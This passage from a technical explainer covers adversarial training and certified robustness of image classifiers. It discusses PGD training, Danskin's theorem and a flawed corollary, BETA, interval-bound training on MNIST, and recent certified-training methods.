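The proofs are also only as reliable as the software. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for another established tool, nnenum, and one for α,β-CROWN. Some disagreements come from rounding, because a verifier analyses the network as if it used exact arithmetic, while the network actually runs in finite precision, and the two can give different labels close to a decision boundary. The organisers tightened their rules in 2026 because, under the earlier tolerance, two contradictory answers could in principle both count as correct.

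A false proof is also hard to notice if no other tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks address this by using problems with known answers. One encodes 3-SAT puzzles as ReLU networks, much as the proof that verification is NP-complete does. The other contains counterexamples that its designers hid from attacks such as PGD, so any tool that claims a proof for these problems is wrong. In the longer term, the organisers want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

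## The digit network trained on its own adversarial examples

The tutorial's fourth chapter uses the attacks and bounds from the third to train networks. Exact search is too slow because it would require solving an integer program for every image on every pass over the data. Kolter and Mądry therefore train one network on attacks, which give lower bounds on the worst-case loss, and another on relaxed upper bounds. The first method, adversarial training, attacks the network and then trains it on the altered images. The method is intuitive, but showing that it should lower the worst-case loss takes some mathematics, and the best-known version of the argument contains a mistake.

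### The gradient of a maximum

For a single image x with true class y, let g(θ, δ) be the loss on x + δ. The worst-case loss is

φ(θ) = max over δ in Δ of g(θ, δ),

and gradient descent needs the gradient of φ with respect to θ. The difficulty is that a change in θ may also change which δ is worst.

Danskin's theorem, which dates from the 1960s, solves this problem under three conditions. The set Δ must be compact, which an ℓ∞ ball is because it is bounded and includes its own edge. For every fixed δ, g must have a gradient with respect to θ. That gradient must also vary continuously as θ and δ change. The slope of φ in any direction v is then

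φ′(θ; v) = max over δ\* of v·∇g(θ, δ\*),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and δ\* ranges over all the perturbations that attain the maximum. If only one perturbation attains it, φ has an ordinary gradient:

∇φ(θ) = ∇g(θ, δ\*).

The trainer can therefore find the worst δ, hold it fixed, and differentiate the loss as if δ were part of the image.

The trainer can ignore the movement of the worst δ when computing the gradient. If θ changes to θ′, the attacker can still use the old δ\*, so φ(θ′) is at least g(θ′, δ\*). The two are equal when θ′ = θ, so their difference has a minimum of zero there. A differentiable function has zero slope at a minimum, so φ(θ′) and g(θ′, δ\*) must have the same gradient at θ′ = θ.

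For example, suppose a model has one parameter θ, the attacker chooses δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is θδ. The worst δ is 1 or −1, whichever has the same sign as θ, so the worst-case loss is φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 2, the worst δ is 1. The derivative of θδ with respect to θ is δ, so it equals 1, which is also the slope of |θ| at 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves θ to 1.9, and the worst-case loss falls from 2 to 1.9.

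Now suppose a poor attack returns δ = −0.5. The derivative is −0.5, so gradient descent moves θ to 2.05. The loss at the chosen δ falls from −1 to −1.025, so training appears to work, but the worst-case loss rises to 2.05.

An inexact attack isn't always so harmful. With δ = 0.5, θ moves in the right direction at half the speed, but with δ = 0 the derivative is zero and θ doesn't move. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a similar case, in which a wrong answer to the inner problem leaves gradient descent stuck.

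In *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, Kolter and Mądry acknowledge that the theorem applies only when the attack finds the exact maximum, and that it is very hard to say anything formal otherwise. They go ahead on empirical grounds, because the theorem seems to come closer to holding as the attack improves. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) makes the same admission and notes that adversarial training generally works well in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

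### The training loop

Each update of the network takes four steps:

1. Take a batch of 100 training images and set the total gradient to zero.
2. For each image, run PGD against the current θ to find a damaging δ.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on x + δ with respect to θ, holding δ fixed, and add it to the total.
4. Divide the total by 100, multiply it by the learning rate, and subtract the result from θ.

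In PyTorch, the loop differs from ordinary training by one extra line and one extra term:

```python
for x, y in train_loader:
    delta = pgd(model, x, y, eps=0.1, alpha=0.01, steps=20)
    loss = F.cross_entropy(model(x + delta), y)
    opt.zero_grad()
    loss.backward()
    opt.step()
```

The function `pgd` returns δ as plain numbers, so PyTorch doesn't trace how δ depended on θ through the 20 attack steps. Danskin's theorem justifies ignoring that dependence. In the notebook's version, the attack also leaves unwanted gradients on the network's parameters, so the code has to clear them before the training step.

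The main drawback is the extra computation. Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, as does the training step itself, so an update takes 21 pairs of passes, compared with one in ordinary training.

Kolter and Mądry mention two common refinements. One is to mix in some of the loss on unaltered images, which tends to slightly reduce error on clean images. The other is to start PGD from random points, because otherwise the network can learn a loss surface that is shallow where the attack begins but steep very close by. Their own code trains only on attacked images and starts every attack from δ = 0.

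### From 71% to 2.8%

The experiment uses the convolutional network from the third chapter, with ε = 0.1 and 20 attack steps of size 0.01. Training takes ten passes over the MNIST training set, with a learning rate of 0.1 for the first five and 0.01 for the rest. The notebook prints these error rates for the adversarially trained network:

| Passes completed | Attacked training images | Unaltered test images | Attacked test images |
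|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.54% | 6.89% | 17.02% |
| 2 | 10.09% | 2.05% | 6.23% |
| 5 | 3.17% | 1.07% | 3.41% |
| 7 | 2.03% | 0.87% | 2.76% |
| 10 | 1.83% | 0.85% | 2.83% |

The first training figure is so high because it averages over the whole first pass, including the early batches when the network's accuracy was still near chance.

The ordinary network, which has the same design, finished with a clean error of 1.06% and an attack error of 70.83%. Adversarial training cut the attack error to 2.83%, reducing the number of misclassified test images from 7,083 to 283. The adversarially trained network gets about 85 of those 283 wrong without any attack, so the attack causes only about 200 of the errors.

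The network also misclassified 21 fewer clean images. This is a small difference between single runs, and Kolter and Mądry warn that it is an artefact of MNIST and don't expect it in general.

### Four more attacks and two plots

A network can easily learn to resist the particular attack it trained on, so Kolter and Mądry try four others.

| Attack | Steps | Step size α | Start | Attack error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
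| PGD, as in training | 20 | 0.01 | zero | 2.83% |
| FGSM | 1 | 0.1 | zero | 2.58% |
| PGD, longer | 40 | 0.01 | zero | 2.86% |
| PGD, labelled "small_alpha" | 40 | 0.05 | zero | 2.84% |
| PGD, randomised | 40 | 0.01 | random | 2.84% |

Kolter and Madry introduce the "small_alpha" run as a finer attack with smaller steps, but the code sets α to 0.05, five times the default. Each pixel's change starts at zero, moves by 0.05 at a time and is clipped at 0.1, so it can take only five values: −0.1, −0.05, 0, 0.05 and 0.1. The default step size allows 21. The run therefore tested a coarser attack, and the notebook doesn't test a finer one, such as several hundred steps of 0.001.

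The five results are so close together that the network can't merely have learned to resist one sequence of 20 steps. On the ordinary digit classifier that Haim tested, PGD raised the error more than 33 points above FGSM's result, but here the two attacks' results differ by a quarter of a point. A single large step does nearly as well as 20 small ones if the loss is almost linear within the ball, so adversarial training seems to have smoothed the loss.

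However, all five attacks follow the gradient of the same cross-entropy loss, and only one starts from a random point, which it does just once. If that gradient is misleading for some images, all five may fail on them. Kolter and Mądry say that further tests should include other optimisers and repeated restarts. The interval bound doesn't narrow the range of possible errors, since this network's certified error is 100%. The true worst-case error could in principle be anything from 2.86% upwards, but it is probably near the bottom of that range. On the PGD-trained MNIST network whose exact error Tjeng and colleagues found at the same ε, PGD had underestimated that error by less than one percentage point.

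Kolter and Mądry also plot the loss around the first test image for both networks. One axis follows the signs of the gradient, and the other a random pattern of signs. The ordinary network's loss climbs steeply along the gradient axis and, further out, along the random axis too. The robust network's loss would look completely flat on the same scale. Kolter and Mądry conclude that the robust models "do appear to be genuinely robust" and don't merely obscure the direction in which the loss rises, but say the plots can't rule out a steep direction elsewhere.

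The plots are weaker evidence than the attacks because they cover only two directions in a 784-dimensional space, for one image. They also include points outside the permitted ball. Each axis runs from −0.1 to 0.1 and the code adds the two patterns together, so near the plot's corners some pixels change by up to 0.2.

A flat plot doesn't prove robustness either. The network whose scores were all multiplied by 100 has a gradient of exactly zero, so the plot's gradient axis would have zero length. The other axis is a random direction, and random noise rarely fools a digit classifier. The plot would therefore look flat even though the network is as vulnerable as it was before the scaling.

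### The results of 2017

Mądry and colleagues had used the same method on harder problems. On MNIST they allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, three times the notebook's limit. On CIFAR-10 their limit was 8/255, and they used a wide residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. The table gives the accuracy of their adversarially trained networks.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
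|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, as many steps as in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| Strongest PGD tried | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

Running PGD with more steps and restarts raised the MNIST error from 6.8% to 10.7%, a far larger change than any in the notebook's checks. This is a good reason not to rely on a single run of PGD, especially at a larger ε. Training for robustness also lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered images, which was 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training.

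These results were the best of their time, but the CIFAR-10 figure has since been surpassed. By 2023, RobustBench included a network with 70.69% accuracy at the same ε, even against the stronger AutoAttack.

The 2017 experiments also give the clearest support for Kolter and Mądry's advice to train against a strong attack. When Mądry's group trained the wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples, it correctly classified 90.3% of unaltered images, 95.1% of FGSM-attacked test images and 0.0% of PGD-attacked ones. FGSM therefore made the network more accurate. FGSM uses the true label to choose its perturbation and leaves a recognisable pattern in the image, so a network can learn to read the label from the pattern, which researchers call label leaking. At a small ε the problem may not arise, because the loss is often nearly linear in the ball and FGSM finds almost the same perturbations as PGD.

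Network size also mattered. Some very small MNIST networks gave every image the same label after PGD training, though ordinary training could make them accurate. Mądry's group argued that the boundary between classes has to be more complicated when it must separate whole balls around the images and not just the images themselves.

### When the gradient at the worst δ points uphill

In an appendix, Mądry and colleagues drew a corollary from Danskin's theorem. They claimed that if the gradient of the loss is nonzero at a perturbation that attains the maximum, its negative is a descent direction, so a small enough step along it lowers φ. They acknowledged that the theorem doesn't fully cover real networks, because ReLUs have corners where the gradient jumps and PGD finds local maxima that may not be the highest. They didn't expect the corners to matter in practice, because training would almost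 never land exactly on one. For a local maximum, they argued that the step at least lowers the loss at that adversarial example.

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that the corollary is false even without these gaps, because it mishandles ties between maximisers. In the one-parameter example, every δ between −1 and 1 is a maximiser at θ = 0, since they all give zero loss. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1, so by the corollary, decreasing θ should reduce the worst-case loss, |θ|. But |θ| rises whichever way θ moves. Volkan Cevher, who co-wrote the paper, uses this example in *Mathematics of Data* (2023), a lecture at EPFL in Switzerland, and marks the corollary "proven wrong!"

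The proof in the appendix shows that φ rises along the gradient and concludes that it must fall in the opposite direction. That would follow if φ were differentiable, but at a tie φ can have a corner, where the slope in one direction doesn't determine the slope in the other. For example, a loss of |θ| rises in both directions from θ = 0.

This case is fairly harmless, because θ = 0 is already the best choice. With a second parameter, the advice can be wrong even when an improvement is available. Let the loss be 2δθ₁ + θ₂, with δ between −1 and 1, so that

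φ(θ₁, θ₂) = 2|θ₁| + θ₂.

At (0, 0), every δ is again a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives the gradient (2, 1), and a step of size t against it leads to (−2t, −t), where φ = 4t − t = 3t. The step increases the worst-case loss however small the learning rate is, even though lowering θ₂ alone would have reduced it.

Danskin's full formula accounts for this because it uses all the maximisers. The gradients at δ = 1 and δ = −1 are (2, 1) and (−2, 1). Their average is (0, 1), and a step against that lowers φ by t. Latorre and colleagues built a method on this idea, called Danskin's Descent Direction, or DDi. It collects several adversarial examples for the same images and looks for the weighted average of their gradients that gives the steepest descent. In this example, that is the shortest of the possible weighted averages.

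In real networks, several perturbations could plausibly tie for the highest loss. Mądry's group restarted PGD, 100,000 times on some images, and found separate peaks with similar losses. In a seminar talk at the University of Warwick, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher used similar measurements as evidence that the worst perturbation is typically not unique.

But if the losses are only similar, and one perturbation is even slightly worse than the rest, φ has an ordinary gradient and the corollary holds, though perhaps only for a tiny step. In the one-parameter example at θ = 0.05, the descent direction correctly points towards zero, but a learning rate of 0.2 overshoots to −0.15 and triples the worst-case loss.

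Latorre and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and training was more stable. These networks had smooth activations instead of ReLUs and no batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales each unit's values using the current batch. For the usual networks, which have both ReLUs and batch normalisation, PGD training still did better, and the researchers write that current theory can't explain why. Cevher told his students that in practice "the lack of descent does not seem to matter".

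The two-parameter example suggests one reason. After the bad step to (−2t, −t), the unique worst perturbation is δ = −1, with gradient (−2, 1). The next step leads to (0, −2t), where φ = −2t. Together, the two steps lower the worst-case loss by exactly as much as two steps in the ideal direction would. Because adversarial training recomputes δ at every update, it can lower the worst-case loss overall even though some steps raise it. In a real network, averaging over 100 images probably smooths the descent further.

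This also affects how much of the tutorial is wrong. Kolter and Mądry's notes present the result as a way to compute a "(sub)gradient". For a convex function, a subgradient is the slope of any line or plane that touches the function at a point and never rises above it. At θ = 0, for example, every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient of |θ|. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states a version of the theorem for losses convex in the parameters, where the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient of φ. A step against a subgradient can raise the function, but repeated steps of suitably shrinking size still approach the minimum.

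The notes are therefore right about the linear classifier, whose loss is convex. A deep network's loss is not convex in θ, but *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives a generalised theorem that covers ReLU networks and still requires at least one exact maximiser. The stronger claim about descent directions is false, and *TEAM* (2020), which proposes another attack, repeats it almost word for word.

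Research on language has since taken up the correction. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains how a training step on the worst example can increase the worst-case loss, and adapts DDi to text models by averaging over a finite set of adversarial examples.

### One loss for two players

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object to the choice of loss. The trainer and the attacker both care about mistakes, counted as 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Gradient descent can't use that count because it is flat almost everywhere and then jumps, so both players use cross-entropy instead. This works for the trainer because cross-entropy divided by log 2 is always at least as large as the count of mistakes, so making it small forces the count down. But an attacker who makes the cross-entropy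 large may not cause more mistakes, because an upper bound can rise without the count rising too.

Cevher's lecture illustrates this with four classes. Suppose the attacker has two perturbations to choose from:

| Perturbation | Probability of true class | Highest wrong class | Cross-entropy | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | wrong |
| B | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1.35 | right |

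An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks B and fails, although A would have worked.

The cross-entropy can be arbitrarily large without a mistake, as Robey and colleagues say, only if there are arbitrarily many classes. When a network with ten classes gives the right answer, the true class has a probability of at least 0.1, so the loss is at most log 10, or about 2.3. Any perturbation that pushes the loss above this limit has fooled the network. For 1,000 classes the limit is 6.9, and the pig attack reached a loss of 14, about twice that. The mismatch between loss and mistakes should therefore matter most for robust networks, whose losses under attack are much lower.

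They also go too far in their abstract when they write that using cross-entropy "voids all guarantees" of robustness. If the trainer knows the true maximum of the cross-entropy over the ball, dividing it by log 2 still gives an upper limit on the worst-case error. The guarantee fails when the attack doesn't find the true maximum, which was already a problem. The limit can also be looser than necessary, as it is for perturbation B, and training may then adjust the network for images it already gets right.

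Their remedy is to give the players different objectives. The attacker maximises the largest margin by which any wrong class beats the true one:

maximise over δ in Δ and j ≠ y: h(x + δ)ⱼ − h(x + δ)_y,

where h(x + δ)ⱼ is the network's score for class j. If the maximum is positive, the attacker has found an adversarial example. Otherwise, none exists, so the attacker loses nothing by replacing the count of mistakes with the margin. The trainer then minimises cross-entropy on the attacker's choice. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the attacker isn't maximising the quantity that the trainer minimises.

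The new objective is exact, but finding its maximum is as hard as before. Robey and colleagues use a gradient attack called BETA, for "best targeted attack". It runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin.

BETA performs very well as an attack. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, 30 steps of BETA gave accuracies within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's, although AutoAttack ran for longer and used restarts. AutoAttack includes a targeted version of PGD that, with the same number of steps, was slightly stronger than BETA on eight of the networks and equal on the ninth. So researchers who evaluated defences with AutoAttack were already using an attack based on score differences.

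The paper's more ambitious claim is that the shared cross-entropy loss causes robust overfitting, in which a network's accuracy under attack on test images peaks partway through training and then falls. Robey and colleagues trained a standard 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and compared its final version with the best one saved during training. In the table, APGD is the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack, and the last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks they tried.

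| Training attack | Version | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | APGD | Lowest of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | best | 83.71% | 46.74% | 44.36% | 43.64% |
| PGD, 10 steps | final | 83.21% | 39.90% | 42.62% | 39.45% |
| BETA, 10 steps | best | 85.37% | 45.67% | 44.32% | 44.32% |
| BETA, 10 steps | final | 85.30% | 45.39% | 44.12% | 44.12% |

Training with BETA prevented most of the decline. The PGD-trained network lost about four points under its strongest attacks, while the BETA-trained one lost 0.2. But if the trainer saves the best version of each network during training, as is common, the two methods end up less than a point apart. Oddly, the final PGD-trained network was nearly three points more accurate under APGD than under plain PGD, although APGD is usually the stronger attack.

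The experiment doesn't isolate the cause either. BETA runs a separate search for each of the nine wrong classes, so with ten steps per search it computes 90 gradients per image, while PGD computes ten. The paper has no comparison with PGD training that uses the same amount of computation. The difference may come from the separate objectives, the extra computation or the greater variety of perturbations.

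Using more steps per search made the networks more robust but less accurate on ordinary images. With 5, 10 and 20 steps, the best BETA-trained networks had 44.0%, 45.7% and 50.0% accuracy under ten-step PGD, and 87.0%, 85.4% and 82.1% accuracy on ordinary images. The gain in robustness fits Kolter and Mądry's advice about strong attacks, but the notebook's MNIST results show no such drop in ordinary accuracy.

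A related method, by Poorya Mianjy and Raman Arora, has convergence guarantees for two-class problems. Their attacker maximises a "reflected" cross-entropy, which reverses the sign of the margin, computes the loss, and then reverses the sign of the result. With two classes, both versions have the same worst perturbation because both depend only on the margin. But the reflected loss stays steep when the network is confident and correct, while ordinary cross-entropy flattens and PGD on its raw gradient barely moves.

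Robey kept the stronger diagnosis in his 2025 thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, where he calls using one surrogate loss for both players a "fundamental flaw".

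## The digit network trained on a certified bound

The attacks fooled the adversarially trained network on less than 3% of the test images, but failed attacks can't show that the rest are safe. Kolter and Mądry therefore apply the interval bound from the third chapter to the same network. At ε = 0.1 the certified error is 100%, because each of the 10,000 test images has at least one wrong digit that the bound can't rule out. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* reports that ε had to be below 0.001 for the bound to verify anything. At ε = 0.0001 the certified error is 2.61%.

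That limit is about a fortieth of one brightness level, so an attacker couldn't alter a stored image at all. Even at that limit, the bound fails to certify about 176 images that the network classifies correctly.

### How the intervals grow

An interval can be written as a centre μ and a radius r. A layer with weights W and constants b turns them into

new centre = Wμ + b,  new radius = |W|r,

where |W| holds the absolute weights. Positive and negative terms can cancel in the centre but not in the radius, so the radius usually grows much faster.

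PyTorch's default starting weights give a rough idea of how much faster. A unit with n inputs starts with weights spread evenly between −1/√n and 1/√n, so their absolute values add up to about √n/2, and the layer multiplies the radius by that sum. In the six layers of the notebook's network, n is 9, 288, 288, 576, 3,136 and 100, which gives factors of about 1.5, 8.5, 8.5, 12, 28 and 5. The ReLU after each of the first five layers roughly halves the radius. Together, these steps multiply the radius by almost 6,000.

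The bound then allows each score to move by about 570 in either direction when ε = 0.1, and by about 0.6 when ε = 0.0001. A margin of 10 already corresponds to a confidence of more than 99.99%, so a range of 570 is useless, while 0.6 is narrow enough to certify most images. This is only an estimate because training changes the weights, but it fits the values of ε at which the notebook's bound starts to work.

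Better verifiers also struggle with adversarially trained networks. In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of methods for training verifiable networks, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a seven-layer MNIST network with PGD at ε = 0.1. A branch-and-bound verifier failed to certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. The network could still be safe on those images. Exact search proved most of the test images safe on the much smaller PGD-trained network that Tjeng and colleagues checked.

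### Minimising the bound itself

Kolter and Mądry's remedy is to train the network so that the bound becomes useful. For each wrong class j, let mⱼ be the interval bound's lower limit on the true class's score minus the score of class j. The training loss is

log(1 + Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ)).

This is the cross-entropy loss of an imaginary score list with 0 for the true class and −mⱼ for each wrong class. For any permitted δ, the real loss has the same form, with the real margins in place of the limits. The real margins are never smaller than the limits, so the real loss is never larger than this one. In PyTorch, the loss takes two lines:

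```python
low = margin_lower_limits(model, x, y, eps)  # one per class, 0 for the true class
loss = F.cross_entropy(-low, y)
```

For example, suppose an unaltered image has margins of 5 and 3 over two wrong classes, for a loss of 0.05. If the interval bound gives lower limits of 2 and −1, the training loss is log(1 + e⁻² + e¹), or about 1.35. Part of the difference may come from loose intervals, and part from treating each wrong class separately, as if the attacker could use a different perturbation for each. This separate treatment would usually make the bound somewhat too high even if the limits on every margin were exact.

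Lowering this loss can change the network so that the bound becomes tighter. In the tiny network from the discussion of verification, the margin was 1.5 − relu(δ) − relu(−δ), with δ between −1 and 1. Its true minimum was 0.5, but the interval bound was −0.5. If training shrinks the weight on both units from 1 to 0.5, the true minimum rises to 1 and the interval bound rises to 0.5, which proves the network safe. The gap between the two shrinks from 1 to 0.5.

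The archived copy of the chapter breaks off where it should explain this. Kolter and Mądry call the point subtle but important, and their restatement of it ends at "if we train an empirically". From the context, they probably meant to contrast an empirically robust network, for which the bound is useless, with one trained on the bound.

The code in the archived copy also has two mistakes. It defines the function `epoch_robust_bound` but calls it as `epoch_robust_err`, so running the code as printed gives an error instead of the 100%. Another function, `robust_bound_error`, uses a variable `bounds` that it never defines, but nothing calls that function, so the results are unaffected. A later version of the notebook may have corrected both mistakes.

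### Why training has to start with a small ε

Kolter and Mądry warn that if training starts at ε = 0.1, the network collapses to giving all ten digits equal probability and never recovers. With newly initialized weights, the bound allows the scores to move by hundreds, so the loss is also in the hundreds. Shrinking the weights is the quickest way to reduce the loss. A network that ignores its input is perfectly robust, and if it gives every digit a probability of 0.1, its loss is log 10, or about 2.3.

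A single weight shows why the network can get stuck there. Suppose the last layer multiplies a feature by w to get the margin, and the feature lies within r of a positive value s. The lower limit on the margin is ws − |w|r. If r is larger than s, any non-zero w makes the limit negative, so the best choice is w = 0. But when w is 0, the earlier layers don't affect the loss, so they get no gradient and can't learn to make r smaller. With a small ε, r starts out smaller than s, so a positive w lowers the loss and the earlier layers can learn while ε grows.

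The notebook therefore raises ε in steps. The first pass over the data uses ε = 0, which is ordinary training because the intervals have no width. The next four passes use 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.01. The five after that use 0.05, and the last 15 use 0.1. The table shows some of the 25 passes.

| Pass | ε in training | Training loss | Clean error | Certified error at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
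| 1 | 0 | 0.83 | 3.38% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 2.29% | 100% |
| 6 | 0.05 | 1.72 | 16.22% | 82.85% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 5.71% | 16.92% |
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 6.84% | 12.99% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 6.13% | 11.63% |
| 25 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 5.15% | 9.67% |

Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 nearly undid the training. The loss rose to 1.72, not far below the 2.3 of a collapsed network, and clean error rose sevenfold. The network recovered over the next four passes. At the end of pass 10, the bound certified 83% of the test images at ε = 0.1, although the network had not yet trained at that value.

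Kolter and Mądry say they picked the schedule "rather randomly". The certified error was still falling at the end and changed by more than a percentage point between some consecutive passes, so a longer or better-tuned run would probably have reached a lower error.

### What the three error rates guarantee

The trained network misclassifies 515 of the 10,000 test images without an attack, a clean error of 5.15%. Under 40-step PGD it misclassifies 779 (7.79%), so at least that many images are vulnerable. The bound proves that the network classifies 9,033 images correctly under any attack within ε = 0.1, so no such attack can cause more than 967 mistakes, a certified error of 9.67%.

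The true worst-case error on the test set is therefore between 7.79% and 9.67%. The gap comes from 188 images for which PGD found no adversarial example and the certified bound did not rule one out. Exact search could settle each of them.

Some of them may well be vulnerable. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a picture of an 8 that a small network still classified correctly after 200 steps of PGD from each of ten random starts. Exhaustive search found a perturbation within the same limit of 0.1 that made the network classify it as a 2.

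If the attacker must produce valid images, the upper limit still holds but the lower one may not, because some of PGD's 779 successes may depend on invalid pixels. Neither limit applies directly to new images. If these came from the same source as the test set, random sampling alone could raise or lower the certified error by about 0.6 percentage points.

### Comparing the two robust networks

The notebook's two robust networks differ in more than their training loss.

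| | Adversarial training | Interval training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 0.85% | 5.15% |
| Error under 40-step PGD | 2.86% | 7.79% |
| Certified error | 100% | 9.67% |
| Strides of the four convolutional layers | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 1, 2 |
| ReLU units | 47,140 | 28,324 |
| Passes over the data | 10 | 25 |
| Learning rate | 0.1, then 0.01 | 0.1 throughout |

The second network's first layer has a stride of 2, meaning its filters move two pixels at a time, so it halves the image's width and height one layer earlier than the first network does. It has the same number of parameters as the first network but 40% fewer ReLU units. Kolter and Mądry don't say why they changed the stride. In the notebook, the line that would reduce the learning rate in the interval-trained run is commented out. In the adversarial run, attack error fell from 3.41% to 2.90% just after that reduction.

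The interval-trained network took less computation to train than the PGD-trained one, despite its 25 passes. The notebook's bound takes about as much computation as four ordinary runs through the network, while 20-step PGD with a training step takes 21.

Mao and colleagues allow a fairer comparison because they trained the same seven-layer design with both methods on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and tuned the settings. The PGD-trained network had a clean error of 0.53% and an attack error of 1.03%. The interval-trained one had a clean error of 1.13%, an attack error of 1.73% and a certified error of 1.74%. Its clean error was therefore about 0.6 percentage points higher than the PGD-trained network's, compared with a gap of 4.3 points in the notebook. Most of the notebook's gap probably comes from its simple training recipe. The interval-trained network's attack and certified errors are only 0.01 points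 apart, partly because Mao and colleagues used branch and bound for the final proof.

### Why looser bounds train better networks

At the time of the tutorial, Kolter's own research used Wong and Kolter's convex relaxation instead of intervals. Wong explains in his lecture notes that the duality-based version expands the triangle around each undecided ReLU into a parallelogram. Its bound is usually much tighter than the interval bound but takes longer to compute. The tutorial's notes use intervals for simplicity. According to the notes, the linear-programming relaxation has the same problems to a slightly smaller degree.

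Intervals also turned out to be better for training. Gowal and colleagues used the notebook's basic method but mixed the bound with the ordinary loss. The ordinary loss has all the weight at the start of training and half at the end, which helps preserve clean accuracy. On MNIST, they reduced the best certified error for a single network from 3.67% to 2.23% at ε = 0.1, and from 19.32% to 8.05% at ε = 0.3. They computed these rates with an exact solver, counting an image as vulnerable if neither the solver nor a simpler relaxation could prove it safe. Interval bounds are loose on an arbitrary network, but Gowal and colleagues found that the network adapts during training until the bounds are fairly tight.

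In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network on five bounds at ε = 0.3. They measured each bound's tightness by how many images it could certify on an ordinary network as ε increased, so a higher number means a tighter bound.

| Bound | Tightness on an ordinary network | Certified error after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 13.2% |
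| Symbolic intervals | 1.76 | 16.3% |
| CROWN on the last layer, intervals elsewhere | 2.15 | 24.6% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 3.00 | 30.2% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 29.8% |

CROWN is a straight-line relaxation and an ancestor of the verifier α,β-CROWN. It was the tightest of the five on an ordinary network, but training on it gave more than twice the certified error of training on intervals.

This shouldn't happen if training found the best possible weights. If one bound is always at least as tight as another, it certifies every image that the looser bound does, including on the best network that anyone could train with the looser bound. The best result with the tighter bound is therefore at least as good. Jovanović and colleagues prove this as a theorem, and it applies to symbolic intervals, which are strictly tighter than plain ones but did three points worse. So the problem must be in how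 gradient descent uses the tighter bounds.

They identify two causes. The first is discontinuity, where a tiny change in the weights makes the bound jump. For a unit whose input z lies between −1 and u, CROWN uses 0 as the lower line for the output if u is at most 1, and z if u is greater than 1. When u goes from 1 to 1.001, the lower limit on the output therefore drops from 0 to −1, although the real output is never negative. The gradient just before the jump does not reflect this drop.

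The second cause is the bound's sensitivity to changes in the weights. Wong and Kolter's bound is continuous, but its lines have the slope u/(u − l), where l and u are the limits on the unit's input. These limits depend on the weights in earlier layers, and the slope multiplies the weights in later ones. The loss can therefore curve sharply as the weights change, so a gradient step that is expected to lower the loss may raise it a lot. Interval bounds are also continuous, but much less sensitive.

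The explanation fits the five results, and Jovanović and colleagues found support for it on other datasets and networks. It doesn't offer an easy fix, because when they modified the tighter bounds to improve one property, they often made another worse. Later work has smoothed the loss to make tight bounds easier to train with, but Mao and colleagues still call intervals the most effective choice.

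### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

Most of the leading methods now combine the two halves of the tutorial's fourth chapter. MTL-IBP, published in 2024, minimises

(1 − α) · (loss under a PGD attack) + α · (interval bound on the loss),

where α is between 0 and 1. A related method, SABR, runs PGD first and computes intervals only for a small box around the adversarial example. Neither training loss is a true upper bound on the worst case, so a low loss no longer proves anything. The proof comes after training, from a branch-and-bound verifier. For one MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, simpler bounds certified 51% of the test images, while branch and bound certified 63%.

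Two methods from 2026 also use an adversarially trained network as a teacher. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trains the certified network to imitate the activations just before the teacher's last layer. At ε = 2/255, a verifier certified the teacher on 1.2% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images and the student on 64.4%. A student can therefore learn robust features from a teacher whose own robustness can rarely be certified.

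Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replace the attack part of MTL-IBP's loss. Their method, AD-CERT, trains a student network to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that a teacher network gives the unaltered image. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin between classes grows, but matching the teacher's probabilities gives that margin a finite target. If the teacher gives two classes 0.90 and 0.05, the student's target margin between them is log 18, or about 2.9. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

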